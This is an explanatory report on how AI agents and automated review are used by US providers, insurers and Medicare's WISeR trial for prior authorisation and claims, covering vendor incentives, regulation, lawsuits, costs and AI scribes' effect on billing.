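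Drift is harder to deal with. If an insurer redesigns a form or revises its criteria, an agent may keep sending requests that fail, and a rise in denials may be the first sign. The office can watch for this by tracking each insurer's denials separately, although a small practice will have too few cases to notice quickly.

If a case goes to peer-to-peer review, a clinician has to take over, because the call requires a professional who can discuss alternatives. An agent can help the clinician prepare by putting the disputed criterion, the evidence and the relevant guideline on one page.

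If the payer denies the request, the agent reviews the denial letter, the policy, the chart and the original request. It first has to work out whether the denial is administrative, such as one for a missing code, or medical. It then drafts a correction for an administrative denial, or an appeal arguing that the care is needed for a medical one. Patients and doctors appeal few denials, at least in Medicare Advantage, so a tool that makes appeals cheaper could have a large effect even if it writes them no better than staff do.

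Campos and colleagues built their system for denied claims, which raise similar problems. It includes a model trained on synthetic claims to predict which ones a payer will deny. When they tested the model on claims it had not seen, 80% of those it flagged had been denied, and it caught 76% of all the denials. Another part of the system changes one fact at a time, such as whether the provider had prior approval, and calculates how far the predicted risk of denial falls. The whole analysis takes about 18 seconds. Because the claims were synthetic, the model learned whatever patterns their creators had built in. Real payers use confidential edits, so a change that lowers the predicted risk may make no difference to a real claim.

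The system leaves the final decision on a claim to a person. A person also needs to check each appeal, since the draft may cite a policy that does not apply or describe the patient as sicker than the chart shows. Whoever signs the appeal needs to read the chart as well as the letter, because factual errors are hard to spot in fluent writing.

Companies that sell to providers are also moving into claims. Abridge, whose main product records visits and drafts the notes, launched a tool in September 2026 that compares a hospital's claims with what patients and clinicians said at the bedside (Pennic 2026, *Abridge Enters the Mid-Revenue Cycle with Pre-Bill AI*). Coding staff can use it to correct a claim before submitting it. The same recording might supply evidence for a prior authorisation request, and a company that handled both claims and requests would see more of each case than one that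 only filled in forms.

### What sellers promise and what researchers have measured

Most claims about these products come from the companies that sell them. Tennr, which raised $101 million in 2025 at a valuation of $605 million, says RaeLM is the only vision-language model trained to interpret medical records against payers' criteria. The chief information officer of Norco, an equipment supplier that uses Tennr, said the product was "eliminating hundreds of hours of manual effort each day". That may be true, but Fierce Healthcare gives no error rates, denial rates or approval times for Norco or Tennr's other customers.

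OpenAI has published more detailed results, but its main safety figures concern a different job, handling simulated messages in an EHR inbox. Physicians reviewing GPT-6 Astra's work for OpenAI gave it a 99% safety rating across 325 tasks and called it very or extremely helpful in 93% of 646 assessments, according to Pennic. In one task, the model read a child's fracture notes and weight records, then drafted ibuprofen instructions for the carer and a note for the chart, leaving the instructions unsent and the note unsigned. The figures therefore describe drafts that a clinician would still review, and they don't show whether an insurer would approve a request. OpenAI tested administrative work separately, on standardised workflows.

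OpenAI is also working with CVS Health, Cigna Healthcare, and two makers of clinical note software, Abridge and Ambience. Their projects cover authorisation requests, referrals, discharge planning and contact with patients between visits. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) describes the work as testing. CVS Health and Cigna Healthcare own large insurers, so the same agents could work on both sides of a request. OpenAI lets organisations decide which systems an agent may use and which actions need approval, and keeps logs for later checks. Each organisation still has to decide how closely its staff supervise the agent.

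Some buyers want authorisation and billing in one product. In August 2026 R1, which manages billing for hospitals and other providers, agreed to buy Humata Health, which specialises in AI for prior authorisation. R1 expected to complete the purchase in the third quarter and add Humata's technology to its billing platform (Hughes, 2026, *R1 drills down on AI prior authorizations with Humata buy*). It did not disclose the price. R1 hopes to bring approvals closer to real time. The combined company could also link a request to the later claim and payment across many insurers, if its customers allow it to use their data this way.

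There appears to be no published independent evaluation of a provider-side AI agent handling real requests to insurers. Researchers have mostly used simulations, such as *HealthAdminBench*, which has 135 tasks set in imitations of an electronic health record system, two payer portals and a fax system. A good field trial would compare similar offices with and without an agent. It would also count false statements in the requests, since an agent could reduce denials by overstating the evidence.

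The study closest to such a trial tested older technology, a program that follows fixed rules and does not use AI. *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience* (Chen, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) studied the program, InsightRT, in the radiation oncology practice of Northwell Health, a New York hospital network. When a doctor orders treatment, InsightRT identifies the payer and gathers the facts that payers usually want, such as the cancer's stage and the radiation dose. It then shows the clinic whether the order fits the payer's policy and flags missing facts for staff to enter.

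Three of the practice's seven sites adopted the program one after another from August 2023. The team compared 2,403 cases that went through it with 4,148 that did not. Cases that used the program had a 65% lower denial rate (2.6% instead of 7.6%) and a 34% shorter median time to authorisation (2.8 business days instead of 4.2). Doctors did not significantly change the kinds of treatment they prescribed, so they probably did not win approvals just by ordering what insurers prefer. Doctors' average rating of how clearly they could see payers' policies rose from 1 to 5 on a five-point scale, though only seven answered the survey.

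The study did not assign sites at random, and some of the comparison cases date from 2021, so other factors, such as changes in insurers' behaviour since then, could explain the results. The team counted a case as denied whenever the medical record contained a task to contact the payer, so the count may include some cases that the payer had not formally refused. At least one of the seven authors worked for Siris Medical, which makes the program. The paper's timing data also contain an obvious error, because the median of the earlier waits is given as 4.2 days but the middle half as 1.7 to 2.4 days.

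The mix of sites makes the fall in denials look larger than it was. The main academic site supplied 60% of the cases that used the program but only 35% of the comparison cases, and the denial rate fell further there (from 8.3% to 1.4%) than at the satellite sites (from 7.2% to 4.5%). With the comparison group's mix of sites, the denial rate with the program would have been about 3.4%, still a large reduction of about 55%. The team's own checks also found significant reductions after accounting for site.

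Much of the benefit probably came from showing staff what the payer required before they sent the request. Fixed rules can do this in a single specialty where seven health plans cover most patients. An AI agent might add more in a general practice, where requests are more varied and nobody has turned most of the rules into software. But neither tool can do much to shorten the payer's own review. Even with the program at Northwell, one request in ten took longer than 10.5 to 15.2 business days, depending on the payer.

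## How insurers and Medicare use AI to review requests and claims

Once the rheumatology practice sends its request for etanercept, the insurer decides whether to approve it, and insurers have also automated much of their side of the process. In a survey published in May 2025 by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents US state regulators, 84% of 93 health insurers in 16 states said they used AI or machine learning. That figure includes uses such as fraud detection and customer service, so the share using AI to review requests is probably lower. The survey is more than a year old, and insurers' use of AI has probably risen since.

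### From arrival to decision

The insurer's software first checks whether the patient is a member, whether the drug or service needs approval, and whether the request is a duplicate or urgent. Then it looks for the evidence, using simple rules if the practice typed its answers into a form, or a language model if the practice faxed 30 pages of notes.

The system automatically approves a request that meets every criterion. This patient meets all but Aetna's methotrexate criterion, so her request goes to a nurse, ideally with the unmet criterion marked. The nurse can ask the practice whether the patient has a medical reason to avoid the drug, and approve the request if there is one. Otherwise it goes to a physician, who can refuse it.

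Medicare Advantage insurers approve more than nine in ten requests in full, so software that can only approve requests or pass them to staff could leave staff with a small fraction of the cases if it handled every straightforward approval. The insurer has to choose how strict the software's approval threshold is. A stricter threshold reduces payments for care that the policy doesn't cover, but it also sends more ordinary requests to a queue, where patients wait even though nobody has refused them anything. Providers' agents can also learn what triggers an approval and write their requests to match, and insurers may respond by making the software stricter.

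Software refuses claims far more freely than it refuses prior authorisation requests. A payer's automated checks, called edits, can reject a bill because it is a duplicate or has the wrong code. No clinician needs to look at these refusals because they involve no medical judgement. But an edit can also reject a bill for a blood test because the diagnosis is not on the payer's list for that test. This is formally a mismatch between two codes, but in effect it is a decision that the patient did not need the test. Whether a clinician must be involved can depend on which description the insurer uses.

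### When a clinician signs without reviewing

Cigna's system for such mismatches, called PxDx, is the best-known case. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used it to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes a case. Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it sped up payment for routine tests, and that it could not deny anyone care because it ran after treatment. Patients could still get a bill for the test, though.

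Software can steer a clinician's decision even when the clinician spends longer on each case. In *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, Bair (2026) argues that software can become the real gatekeeper because it works quickly and at scale, and because reviewers depend on its output. If the software misses a note about liver disease, for instance, the nurse may see a summary that gives no reason to make an exception or search the full chart. Software also selects which requests get a close look. If developers train it on past payments, it may flag more requests from clinics whose patients had poor access to specialists or whose staff kept thinner records, even though the written criteria are the same for everyone.

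Bair proposes a "denial trace" for each refusal. It would name the coverage rule and the exact part of it that the request didn't meet, list any missing documents, and state whether the problem was paperwork, medical need or a required earlier treatment. This would make a refusal much easier to contest. It would not prove that the clinician had read the chart, because software can fill in the trace as easily as it writes the summary. An insurer could test directly whether clinicians are checking the software's work by recording how often they overrule it and by inserting some recommendations that the insurer knows to be wrong.

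### Deciding while the patient is in the room

Many refusals result from missing information that the doctor could have supplied during the visit, so several insurers are trying to give an answer before the patient leaves. In June 2025 the large insurers pledged to answer at least 80% of electronic approval requests in real time by 2027, provided the doctor has sent the necessary documents.

Humana has the newest of these projects. In *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot*, Parduhn (2026) reported on December 4 that Humana is working with Ochsner, a Louisiana hospital system, to largely automate the request process inside Ochsner's medical record and authorisation software. Humana is also talking with other hospital systems that want the technology.

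Highmark Health, which owns a large insurer in Pennsylvania, is working with Abridge, whose software records medical visits. The software can compare the conversation with Highmark's criteria and prompt the doctor to ask about an earlier treatment while the patient is still there. Highmark Health is introducing the tool at Allegheny Health Network, a hospital system it also owns.

Optum Real, which Optum launched in October 2025, deals mainly with claims. It lets a provider check a claim against the insurer's rules before or while submitting it, so that staff can fix an error without waiting for a denial. Optum and UnitedHealthcare, the first insurer to use it, both belong to UnitedHealth Group.

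Optum Rx, the group's pharmacy benefit manager, has tested a similar service for drug requests with Cleveland Clinic. It reports that denials for missing information fell by 68% and appeals by 88%. These are the company's own figures, but they are plausible, because software that reads the chart directly should leave fewer blanks, which should lead to fewer appeals. They don't show whether more patients got the drugs they needed, or whether Optum Rx refused fewer requests on medical grounds.

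All four projects connect the insurer's rules directly to the provider's records, whereas ordinary requests connect them only through forms and attachments. An insurer, or a sister company of one, could therefore see more of the patient's chart than it does now. How much more depends on the contract, since the software could send back the whole record or only the facts that a criterion requires.

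### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior approval until January 1, 2026, when it began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS hired a technology company for each state to review requests with AI and clinicians. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports that the rules depend on where the patient receives care and could affect about 6.4 million people.

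The six vendors are Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas and Virtix Health in Washington. R1 agreed to buy Humata in August, so R1 could end up billing for hospitals across the country while reviewing requests for Medicare in Oklahoma.

WISeR covers 13 services, according to Tahir's *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). They include steroid injections into the spine, fusion of the neck bones, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS chose services that are usually elective, have published coverage criteria and have attracted reports of fraud or waste. It excluded emergency care and services that would be dangerous to delay. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports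 that in April CMS postponed two more services, deep brain stimulation and minimally invasive surgery for spinal stenosis, to allow more time to prepare.

According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can send a request to the vendor or to the contractor that ordinarily processes Medicare claims, which forwards it to the vendor. The vendor checks the patient, the provider and the service, then compares the records with Medicare's existing criteria. It should answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. Medicare's claims system also has to create a tracking number for the request, which can take 24 to 36 hours because its mainframes work in batches.

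An approval is valid for 120 days. The vendor can dismiss a request without considering its merits if, for example, the patient's Medicare number is wrong. It can refuse a request if the care does not meet the criteria or the paperwork is inadequate, but the guide requires it to have a clinician review the request first. Since April, vendors have also been able to approve part of a request.

The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask for a peer-to-peer review each time. But Medicare's formal appeals process opens only after a denied claim, so to use it the doctor would have to perform the procedure, bill for it and be refused payment. Few practices are likely to do that for an expensive implant.

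Prior approval is technically optional. A doctor can perform the procedure and send the claim, but Medicare then holds the payment while the vendor requests and reviews the records. The practice has 45 days to supply them, and the vendor has three days to decide once it has everything. Bair warns that long or unpredictable holds could lead practices to demand deposits or stop offering a service. Patients would then lose access without any refusal appearing in the statistics.

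Practices that send at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% of them approved become exempt from review for a year or more. The first exemptions were due in July 2026. The vendor's decisions determine whether a practice reaches 90%, so a strict vendor would also keep more practices under review.

### How WISeR's vendors are paid

CMS pays the vendors a share of the money Medicare saves when a vendor refuses a request or claim. For a refused request, the benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid in that state for visits that included the service, minus the patient's share. CMS reduces the benchmark by the proportion of such claims that its ordinary contractors were already denying in 2025, because the vendor did not create those savings. The guide sets the vendor's share at 25% of the rest, though some reports give it as up to 20%. CMS cuts the vendor's payment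 by up to a tenth if it scores badly on quality.

Suppose the benchmark is $1,000 and the ordinary contractors denied 4% of claims. The vendor earns 25% of $960, or $240, for each refusal that stands. With the worst quality score, it earns $216. It earns nothing for an approval. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), from Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the ordinary contractors are paid for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

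CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that vendors have good reasons to decide correctly the first time. A vendor earns at most one payment per patient and service, and loses it if the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal. It also bears the cost of every further review. A clinician must confirm each refusal, and CMS says it will audit decisions and can withhold payment from poor performers or expel them.

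Whether a vendor profits from wrongly refusing a request depends on how often doctors give up. If a second review cost the vendor $50 and every doctor resubmitted and won, wrongful refusals would lose money. In the $1,000 example, they would become profitable once about 17% of doctors gave up. If the benchmark were $20,000, they would become profitable once about 1% did. The $50 is an assumption, and audits would change the calculation, but the incentive to refuse is clearly strongest for the most expensive services. Most refused requests in Medicare Advantage are never appealed, so it would be risky to rely on doctors to persist. More of them may do so here, though, because resubmitting is easier than appealing.

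CMS's summary describes the payment as a reward for refusing care that does not meet Medicare's criteria. The guide's list of conditions for payment does not exclude refusals for incomplete paperwork. A vendor could therefore receive the payment because a small clinic fails to send a document and then drops the request.

### The case for the trial

Medicare pays most claims without looking at the patient's records. GAO cites a 2016 figure that fewer than 1% of claims undergo any manual review. CMS has cited an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is wasted. Yaver (2026), who studies health policy, criticises the trial in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* but accepts that low-value care may cost more than $100 billion a year. She objects to the trial because older patients often have more health problems and less money to pay for refused care themselves, and because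 rural practices may lack the staff to argue with reviewers.

The choice of services also supports CMS's case. They are mostly planned procedures with public criteria, which CMS has not changed. In principle, a doctor who keeps good records should lose only a few days, but that depends on the vendors answering within three days, and several did not in the first months.

### Errors and delays in the first year

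CMS itself documented many of the problems, in letters that it sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the payment scheme, sued for the trial's records and published the letters in October, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, explain. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, sets out what they found:

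| Vendor | What CMS found | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility; most causes of the backlog were resolved |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients | Joined about a month late; the faults were technical and clinical review was unaffected; it met its deadlines by February 28 |
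| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal, due on January 5, was still not working after an extension to February 5 | None in the released records |

CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its pay. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages also included providers' complaints and reports of harm to patients. Terzo reports from these records that two vendors refused 5,944 requests in three months and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. Judging how strict the vendors were would also require knowing how many requests they received.

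The most detailed figures on delays come from Washington state. Procedures that used to take about two weeks took four to eight because of waits for authorisation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care*, which cited an April report by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, based on data from 16 hospitals. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reported University of Washington Medicine's statement that authorisations at its four hospitals took 15 to 20 days, up from one to three. Part of the delay came from Virtix's software, which let only the employee who had submitted a request see its progress, so a case could stall when that person was off sick. Cantwell's office also relayed hospitals' complaints that refusals often lacked clear reasons and did not match the clinical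 criteria.

Patients also noticed extra trips and paperwork. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. Tahir reports that Curry learned on a February trip that he now needed approval, and had to return about a month later for the injection. The clinic then wanted him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, but he had not gone.

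CMS's own letters confirm the delays, so there is little doubt that they were serious, even though hospitals dislike having their work reviewed and the Washington figures cover only the trial's first few months. The evidence on wrong refusals is weaker, and Hanson notes that the letters do not show that patients lost necessary care. A random sample like the one the HHS inspector took in Medicare Advantage would give a much better answer.

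It is also unclear how much AI contributed to these problems. Unsent letters, a late portal and a login that colleagues could not share are ordinary failures of a rushed launch, and they show little about how well the vendors' models read medical records. The unexplained pattern of refusals in Washington might show more.

### Attempts to stop it

In May GAO concluded that the notice creating WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. HHS, the department that includes CMS, had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO's decision gave opponents a faster way to force a vote on repeal. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reported in June that Democrats were pressing CMS for more data on delays. In July the Senate voted 50–46 along party lines against taking up a repeal.

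Some Republicans also had doubts. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have barred federal spending on WISeR, but the bill stalled. Congress instead passed a temporary budget law that let the trial continue. That law expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, so opponents will soon have another chance to block funding. CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services in future years.

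### Legal limits on automated refusals

Federal law is strictest for Medicare Advantage. Before a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses care on medical grounds, a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review the request. In February 2024, CMS told these insurers that they could use an algorithm to help with decisions, but that each decision must be based on the individual patient's condition rather than on a pattern in a larger data set. CMS proposed more explicit rules on AI in November 2024 but left them out of the final version in April 2025.

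Several states have gone further for the insurers they regulate:

| State | Limit on software | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California | Only a licensed clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and software must consider the patient's own clinical record | January 2025 |
| Texas | An automated system may not make a refusal, wholly or partly | September 2025 |
| Nebraska | AI may not be the sole basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary | January 2026 |
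| Arizona | A medical director must review each medical refusal and use independent judgement | July 2026 |

Nebraska's law lets software recommend a refusal as long as the reviewer has some other basis for it. The word "partly" in Texas's law could rule out such recommendations altogether if regulators read it literally. Arizona's law is aimed at doctors who sign refusals without thinking, the problem in the Cigna case, but regulators would need records of how reviewers work to enforce it.

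These state laws generally do not apply to self-funded employer plans, which cover most workers with employer insurance, because a federal law on employee benefits overrides them. Federal rules require those plans to consult a health professional when deciding an appeal that depends on medical judgement, but do not explicitly require this for the first refusal. Since patients appeal few refusals, software could refuse a worker's request or claim without a clinician ever looking at the case. A patient with the same insurer in a plan that California regulates would have more protection.

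State laws may also face federal opposition. A December 2025 presidential order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) says the AI legislation before Congress is worth watching because it could replace the states' protections or add to them.

### Lawsuits over algorithms

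The main lawsuits began before most of these laws existed, so they rest largely on what insurers promised their customers. In November 2023 the families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They said its insurance business had relied on nH Predict to cut off nursing-home care. The program uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will need such care. UnitedHealth says the program is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

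The families claim that the program is wrong 90% of the time, citing the fact that about nine in ten of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. Reversal rates are weak evidence about the refusals nobody appealed.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and a court can decide whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare covers. In December 2023, members of Humana's plans had filed a similar suit in Kentucky over the same program.

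The suit against Cigna over PxDx, filed in California in July 2023, also depends on the wording of the insurer's plans, which said that a medical director would determine whether care was necessary. In March 2025 the court allowed part of the suit to proceed. It did not accept that this wording could mean letting an algorithm decide.

If the patients win on these grounds, insurers may have to pay damages for past refusals. They could then rewrite their plan documents, leaving future patients to rely on the statutes. But the lawsuits can uncover evidence that outsiders rarely see, such as how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they departed from the software's estimate.

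## What happens to costs when both sides automate

Providers and payers both hope AI will cut their spending on paperwork. Nearly 60% of medical health plans and 25% of providers reported using AI in 2025, according to CAQH figures in AJMC's *Artificial Intelligence Grows Across Health Care, Led by Administrative Processes* (2026). Total costs would fall if each side only did its existing work faster, but each may send more requests, questions and appeals when sending them costs almost nothing.

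### The cost of each cycle

A payer spends about $40 to $50 on each prior authorisation submission and a provider $20 to $30, so each one costs the two sides about $70 in total, using the midpoints. The Peterson Health Technology Institute took these estimates from *Perceptions of prior authorization burden and solutions* (Sahni, Istvan and colleagues, 2024), which took them from a 2023 paper. They are averages, so a simple request probably costs much less and a disputed one much more.

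Suppose one case in five needs a second cycle. The average case then takes 1.2 cycles and costs $84. The table shows how AI could change that, using assumed savings and numbers of cycles:

| Scenario | Cycles per case | Provider's cost | Payer's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.2 | $30 | $54 | $84 |
| AI halves both sides' cost per cycle | 1.2 | $15 | $27 | $42 |
| AI halves both sides' cost per cycle, and cycles double | 2.4 | $30 | $54 | $84 |
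| Only the provider automates, at $5 a cycle, and sends more | 1.8 | $9 | $81 | $90 |
| AI halves both sides' cost per cycle and catches every gap before submission | 1.0 | $12.50 | $22.50 | $35 |

If AI halves the cost of a cycle but doubles the number of cycles, the total cost stays the same. When only the provider automates, it cuts its own cost by 70%, but the total cost rises because the payer has more messages to answer by hand. These figures exclude the price of the AI.

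Appeals alone are unlikely to double the number of cycles. If patients and doctors had appealed every Medicare Advantage denial they left unchallenged in 2024, insurers would have made only about 7% more decisions, although an appeal takes more work than an ordinary request. To double the total, insurers would have to ask many more questions or doctors send many more requests.

Automation can also reduce the number of cycles, as Optum Rx reported when its software read the chart before the request went in. But Sahni and colleagues note that electronic prior authorisation, an older technology, can speed up decisions but has not cut providers' workload or the cost of filling in forms as much as people expected.

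### What the Peterson workshop found

In January 2026 the Peterson institute brought together leaders from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. Its April report concluded that AI may lower the cost of prior authorisation for a single organisation but has not lowered it for the system as a whole. Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges increase the number of messages about each request. One provider said, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing."

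The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not who said it. That helps executives speak frankly, but it also means readers can't tell how many executives had seen bot wars, or whether they had a reason to blame the other side. The report gives no count of messages per request. Its conclusion about total costs rests on a lack of evidence that they have fallen, since nobody has measured them before and after automation. The workshop is good evidence that automated back-and-forth happens, but weak evidence of how common it is. Researchers can set a provider's agent against a payer's in a simulation and count the exchanges, but real offices may behave differently.

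Caroline Pearson, the institute's executive director, told Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) that nobody currently has an incentive to use AI in ways that remove friction. The insurers' group AHIP responded that health plans were using AI responsibly to improve care and reduce costs. Even if a hospital or insurer cuts its costs, it may keep the savings. Suhas Gondi, chief medical officer at Health Strategy, told Axios that companies pass savings on only when competition forces them to, and a few large companies dominate many US healthcare markets.

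### Cheaper review of a flawed process

In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) summarise their January article in *Health Affairs*, which describes an AI arms race between insurers and providers. They note that prior authorisation already caused delays and wrongful refusals before AI. Besides the risk of higher administrative costs, cheaper reviews could "supercharge a flawed process", because an insurer that spends less on each review can afford to do more of them.

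They also worry about tools that learn from past decisions. For example, a hospital might use software to predict which refusals it could win on appeal. If an insurer has rarely reversed its refusals of a certain treatment, the software will recommend against appealing them. The insurer then faces fewer challenges and has less reason to change, even if the refusals were wrong.

Mello and colleagues also see possible benefits for patients, including faster approvals and easier appeals. Easier appeals would discourage wrongful refusals, because an insurer saves money on one only if nobody successfully challenges it. They say there is still little concrete evidence of how well these tools work, so their argument is mainly a warning about incentives.

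Mello and colleagues propose safeguards that would use up some of the savings. They want insurers to attest that AI handles only straightforward approvals, and that a clinician assesses every harder case without a summary and recommended refusal from the software. They accept that this would save less time, because reviewers would have to read more of the file themselves.

### Paperwork as a way of rationing care

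Prior authorisation saves insurers money partly because it is a nuisance. Insured patients pay only part of the price of a drug, so price does little to discourage them from taking one that is only slightly better than a cheaper alternative. Prior authorisation adds paperwork that takes up the doctor's time. Economists call such a hurdle an ordeal, because people will go through it only if they think the result is worth the trouble. Alpert and Sun (2025), in *Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden*, describe prior authorisation as one of the most widely used ways of rationing drugs in Medicaid without using prices.

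Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, measured how much prior authorisation saves in Medicare's drug programme. They studied low-income people, who pay almost nothing for covered drugs. Medicare randomly assigns a plan to those who don't choose one, and 91% of those in the study stayed in their assigned plan. The plans restricted different drugs. In New York in 2009, six of the nine plans covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and two of those six required approval. The team could therefore compare similar people in the same region and year whose plans had different rules for the same drug.

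Requiring approval cut use of a drug by 26.9%, about the same effect as charging patients $441 more per prescription. About half of the patients it deterred took another drug of the same type, and the rest took none. The reduction was slightly larger among non-white and older patients.

The restrictions lowered drug spending by about $96 per person per year, or 3.6%, and cost providers and payers about $10 in paperwork. The $10 figure relies on earlier studies' estimates of the cost of each request, which would have to be almost ten times too low for the paperwork to cancel the savings.

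It is much less clear whether patients were better off overall. The team used people's responses to prices to estimate what the forgone drugs were worth to patients. The loss was about $56 per person per year if the paperwork deterred only those who valued the drugs least, well below the $86 left after paperwork, but about $207 if it deterred people at random. The data on patients' health were too imprecise to show either harm or benefit.

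These figures suggest that AI could raise spending even if it made the paperwork free. Eliminating the $10 paperwork cost would save nothing overall if patients resumed just over a tenth of the drug spending that the paperwork had prevented. Some of that spending might be worthwhile, since many of the deterred patients had been taking no drug.

Insurers could also respond by restricting more drugs. Brot and colleagues simulated requiring approval for every drug that plans covered without restriction, and found that the extra paperwork would cost more than the requirement saved. If paperwork cost less, it would be worthwhile to review more drugs. Doctors would have less work per request but might have to send many more.

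How much rationing would remain depends on why the paperwork works. When a doctor fills in the form by hand, the effort suggests that they think the patient needs the drug. An agent that effortlessly completes every form removes that signal, but the form still contains facts about the patient. Brot and colleagues cite research on physical therapy in which most of the benefit came from monitoring rather than from the hassle. If drugs are similar, insurers could keep most of the benefit without the hassle, as long as the agents fill in the forms truthfully.

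The study covers 2007 to 2015, when most offices sent these forms by fax, and it includes only low-income Medicare patients. The savings could be quite different for scans or for people with employer insurance.

### AI scribes and higher bills

AI also affects how much doctors bill. Doctors charge for office visits at levels from one to five, depending on how complex the visit is or how long it takes, and their notes have to justify the level. An AI scribe listens to the visit and drafts the note. It can record details a busy doctor would leave out, and a fuller note can support a higher charge.

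*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors at UCSF Health in California who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not. After adoption, scribe users billed 1.81 more relative value units a week, the units Medicare uses to set payments. The increase was worth about $3,044 a year per doctor, and insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims. Most of the gain probably came from seeing 0.8 more patients a week, because the amount billed per visit rose by only 0.04 units, or 0.8 units a week for a doctor with 20 visits. Doctors chose whether to use the scribe, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

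That revenue may not cover the cost of the scribe. NIHCM's *Research Insights* puts the price at $300 to $500 per user per month, while the gain at UCSF was about $254 at Medicare's rates. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports a gain of only $167 a month. Hospitals may think the time saved is worth the difference, but it also gives them a reason to bill more visits at higher levels, and many vendors advertise higher billing as a benefit.

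Other estimates are larger. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) followed 1,868 doctors at a hospital network that gave them access to Abridge's scribe in stages. Doctors saw five or six more patients a month and billed about three more visits at level 4 or 5. Their billed work rose by about 35 units a month, more than four times the increase at UCSF. The paper reports this as a rise of about 20%, but 35 units is 15% of the earlier average it gives, 226.8. The Peterson institute cites a case study of customers of Suki, another scribe company, in which revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month.

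Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* examined six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new ones. Scribes probably explain only part of this, because the period starts before most doctors had them and the coding rules changed in 2021. The study also had no comparison group. In doctors' offices generally, level 4 visits rose from 38.5% to 45% of established patients' visits between 2018 and 2023. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health is using Medicare claims to study how scribes affect coding and spending, which should give a better national estimate.

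### More accurate coding can still cost more

A higher bill may be more accurate. In *Policy brief*, Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) explain that busy doctors often omit long-standing conditions or understate how difficult a decision was. Trilliant Health adds that some may have billed too little for fear of breaking federal fraud law. Aslim and colleagues argue that the higher billing levels at the network they studied reflected care that doctors actually gave, but they did not test this.

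An auditor could test it by comparing recordings of visits with the bills, although that network keeps its recordings for only 30 days. So far insurers have mostly looked for mismatches between diagnoses and treatment in claims. A Blue Cross Blue Shield analysis, reported in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, found that hospitals gave many maternity patients a diagnosis but no transfusion or other appropriate treatment for it. The analysis attributed about $22 million in extra spending in 2023 and 2024 to such mismatches. Insurers have an interest in that conclusion, and a patient can have a real condition that her doctors decide not to treat.

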